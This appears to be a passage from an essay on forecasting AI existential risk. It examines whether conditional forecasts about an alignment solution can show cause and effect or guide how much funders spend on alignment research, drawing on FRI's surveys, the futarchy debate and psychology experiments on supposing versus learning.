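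Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. Imagine two coins and a contract on each that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. The organisers will toss only the coin whose contract has the higher price, and will refund everyone who bet on the other. A trader knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and that coin B either always lands heads (a 59% chance) or always lands tails (41%). Coin A is more likely to land heads, but the trader should pay more for a contract on coin B, because if other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

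In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that he has discussed this kind of bias since 1999. He says it arises when information that comes out after traders set prices influences the decision, so it should be small if little relevant information can emerge between the pricing and the decision. By contrast, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* treats the confusion between prediction and causation as serious enough to cripple futarchy on its own.

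A commenter under Dynomight's post offered another defence of the markets, arguing that traders can rely on refunds only while an option looks unlikely to win, so prices may be wrong for unlikely options and still show which option is best. Dynomight would also like to see more of these markets, but would treat their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to weigh sceptically.

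FRI's participants were not trading, so refunds could not distort their answers. They could still infer hidden facts from an event, and Hanson's reply is less reassuring for research milestones than for decisions, because nobody can decide that researchers will solve alignment by 2030. Whether they succeed depends on how hard the problem is and how capable AI becomes in the meantime, and forecasters would learn about both from the result.

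A grant is more like the decisions Hanson has in mind. Forecasters could estimate the risk of catastrophe if a foundation doubles its alignment budget next month, when little else will have changed. If the foundation decided by tossing a coin, forecasters would learn nothing from its choice, so the conditional and causal estimates would be the same. But one grant might change the risk by too little for anyone to estimate. It would be easier to tell forecasters whether to read the question as conditional or causal, as Bensinger's 2021 survey did.

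### Imagined news and real news

Even a forecaster who knows exactly what to suppose may not be able to predict how they would react if it happened. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested whether people reach the same probabilities when they suppose something as when they learn it.

In their first experiment, 40 Princeton undergraduates worked with decks of 20 cards, each showing a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. A student saw the whole deck briefly, shuffled it and drew one card face down. For half the students, the experimenter then uncovered part of the card, such as a green square, and the student estimated the chance that the animal was a dog. The other students saw no part of the card and estimated the same chance supposing that the square was green. Each of them was paired with a student from the first half and received the same questions.

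The learners' estimates were wrong by 9 percentage points on average, and the supposers' by 16. In a second experiment, with 40 new students and different decks, the average errors were 13 points for learners and 21 for supposers. In both experiments, the learner was more accurate than the supposer in 16 of the 20 pairs.

The third experiment was closer to FRI's task, because its 60 students estimated the probabilities of one-off events, in this case the results in swing states in the 1992 US presidential election. Learners watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won one state, and then estimated the chance of the same result in another. Supposers only imagined the first result. A control group considered the second state without any information about the first.

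| Group | Average estimate for the second state | Average penalty for inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the first result | 64% | 0.18 |
| Supposed the first result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Control | 51% | 0.29 |

The penalty is the squared error, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Learning the first result raised estimates 13 points above the control group's. Supposing it raised them by only two points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

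Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to imagine what it would be like to really believe something. In their example, few people could say in advance how discovering lions roaming the neighbourhood would change their other beliefs.

If FRI's sceptics were like these students, some of them might react strongly to a real alignment solution even though they had dismissed it when they imagined it. After a real announcement, they could read the proof, see what the method did on existing systems and hear what other sceptics thought, which they couldn't do in ten minutes of imagining one.

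But only the election experiment shows people reacting too little. In the first card experiment, the supposers' estimates were less accurate than the learners' but further from 50%. The election experiment may also exaggerate the difference. Learners saw Clinton's real result in a state in each of five rounds, so by the last round they had seen five results and the supposers had seen none. And FRI's participants were older, had been discussing AI for weeks, and were mostly serious forecasters.

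Some evidence suggests that people can also overestimate how much they would update. In FRI's biology surveys, forecasters seem to have been less worried by a real AI test result than experts had expected to be when they imagined it. So a stated update may be too small or too large, and nobody has yet established which is more common for news about alignment.

### Five beliefs behind the same answer

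Suppose five sceptics each put the risk at 0.1%, and each would barely change that estimate if researchers solved alignment. Their reasons and their views on funding could still differ widely.

A forecaster who makes a small update might expect researchers to solve the problem in time anyway. McCaslin and colleagues report that people sceptical of AI risk were likely to see alignment as an ordinary technical problem that would be solved when needed. Such a forecaster would hardly be reassured to hear that researchers had reached a milestone, but would be alarmed to hear that the research had stopped.

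This sceptic might, for example, put the chance that researchers solve alignment in time at 99%, and the risk of catastrophe at 0.08% if they do and 2% if they don't. The overall risk is then about 0.1%. A confirmed solution would lower it only to 0.08%, but abandoning the research could raise it to 2%. This sceptic might therefore see little need for more research funding but strongly oppose a cut. The debate's median sceptic gave only a 5% chance of a solution by 2030, but could still have expected one in time, since sceptics generally expected dangerous AI to come much later.

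The next sceptic might think a real solution would help a great deal, but that the milestone would be poor evidence of one. The solution in FRI's question was theoretical, and the concerned group would choose the judges. Rosenberg and colleagues saw the answers as part of a wider pattern, in which the concerned group trusted theoretical arguments and alignment experts more than the sceptics did. If this sceptic thought a real solution would halve the risk, but gave only a 20% chance that the judges had found one, their estimate would fall from 0.1% to 0.09%. A funder who agreed with this sceptic should favour research whose results outsiders can test on real systems, and pay for better tests.

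A solution could also come too late, or developers could fail to use it. Kim, one of the sceptics, summarised the concerned group's case as the view that people won't deploy AGI safely even if they can. If so, money might do more good by making safe methods cheaper to use, or by supporting rules that require them, than by paying for another theoretical advance. If timing is the problem, slowing AI development could be as valuable as speeding up alignment research. Probably few participants in 2023 thought 2030 would be too late, but anyone who now shares Christiano's fears about the next three years might think so.

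Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from people misusing AI will think alignment research addresses the wrong part of the risk, and has more reason to spend on safeguards such as DNA screening. Alignment research is still relevant to misuse because developers need some of the same techniques to train a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably.

The last sceptic might think AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity, even if nobody solves alignment, because killing everyone is so hard. They could still expect misaligned AI to do a lot of harm. The median sceptic in the debate gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, about ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe. Alignment research could prevent many such disasters while hardly changing the answer to FRI's main question.

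Sceptics with low estimates do not necessarily treat the risk as unimportant. Gus considered 1% a high risk. Another sceptic thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

FRI could distinguish these beliefs by asking forecasters a few more questions. For each one, forecasters would hold everything else fixed and give a new estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe.

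| Belief | What to suppose | Answer that would support the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers will solve alignment anyway | All alignment research stops today and never resumes | The risk rises a lot |
| The milestone is weak evidence | The solution really works on powerful systems, whether or not developers use it | The risk falls a lot |
| The solution will come too late or go unused | Every developer adopts a working solution before building AGI | The risk falls much more than if the solution merely exists |
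| Other dangers matter more | No AI system ever acts against the wishes of its developers and users | The risk hardly falls |
| Catastrophe is very unlikely regardless | AGI arrives by 2035 and nobody ever solves alignment | The risk hardly rises |

A single answer could mislead. For example, someone who is sure that AI can't kill everyone would expect little change from any of these events, so their small update on misalignment could be mistaken for a belief that misuse matters more. The question about AGI without alignment would help distinguish these beliefs, as would asking how large they think the risk from misuse is. Many people will also hold several of these beliefs at once.

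A longer list of questions might still miss the real disagreement. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people often disagree because they divide the world up differently. It suggests using another person's breakdown of a problem with one's own probabilities. For instance, FRI's sceptics could assign probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises and say which ones an alignment solution would change.

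A funder with all these answers would still need to know how much a grant raises the chance of success. Suppose a grant raises the chance of an alignment solution from 5% to 6%, and treat the concerned group's medians as causal estimates. A solution would lower the risk from 23.8% to 2%, so the grant would lower it by about 0.22 percentage points. For a sceptic whose estimate would fall from 0.1% to 0.08% with a solution, the same grant would lower the risk by only 0.0002 percentage points, about a thousandth as much.

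Taken literally, though, 0.0002 percentage points still amounts to about 16,000 lives on average, if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. It is unclear whether a funder should take such a figure literally. In the discussion under the 2026 post *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, one participant distrusted any argument that multiplies a small probability by a huge number, because people are bad at estimating small probabilities.

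### Whether the forecasts should guide funding

There are good reasons to doubt even the larger numbers. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, and that little experimental evidence exists on how best to ask for them. FRI's own researchers often find such forecasts hard to make and understand. When superforecasters rated the questions about 2030 twice, the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated.

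The long time span is another difficulty, since most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some types of question, but did much worse than they did over short periods. FRI has run a conditional-tree experiment on baseball games, whose outcomes researchers can check quickly. Good results would show that people can make conditional forecasts, but not that they can make them about an unprecedented technology.

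The 2026 post made a broader case against funding forecasting. Its author, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, estimated that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into the field without tangible results, whereas spending on malaria prevention had saved about 200,000 lives. The author argued that funders can reasonably support an idea with a small chance of a huge benefit, but should stop when the benefit doesn't appear. The author also suspected that forecasting survives partly because it is an enjoyable game that feels productive. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* adds that effective altruist organisations struggle to use forecasting in their own decisions and grants.

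Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive and a co-author of both its studies, shared many of these concerns but thought the work had already been useful. He said that FRI had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. He thought it fairer to compare FRI with organisations that collect data for public use, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure. Governments and philanthropists spend billions on AI policy, so he thought it reasonable to spend a very small share of that on finding out what informed people expect.

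One commenter replied that almost all of this defence concerned AI, so forecasting should have to compete for money with other AI safety work. Rosenberg broadly accepted that comparison. Another critic thought superforecasters' estimates of extinction were far too low, and that FRI's advice might therefore have made companies' policies worse. Confidential examples might convince a funder that FRI influenced a decision, but they can't settle this objection because outsiders can't check whether the decision improved.

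None of Rosenberg's examples involved deciding how much to spend on alignment research, and the existing forecasts are too unstable to support such a decision. A funder would be unwise to move money because a dozen people's median stayed at 0.1% instead of falling to 0.08%. The contrast between that result and the concerned group's fall to 2% is much too large to come from this instability, but it mainly shows where to look for the disagreement.

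One of Rosenberg's few public examples suggests that a better use for small updates is to identify poor measures. The 2022 tournament found that AI's progress on popular benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about its impact, and that AI would probably soon reach top scores on most of them. According to Rosenberg, this helped persuade Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better benchmarks and pay for new ones.

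In the same exchange, Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, said she knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts affect decisions, but was working on one. Researchers could run a similar trial with people who fund AI safety. Some funders would see only how far an alignment solution lowers forecasters' estimates, while others would also see answers to the follow-up questions. The researchers could compare the grants each group chose.
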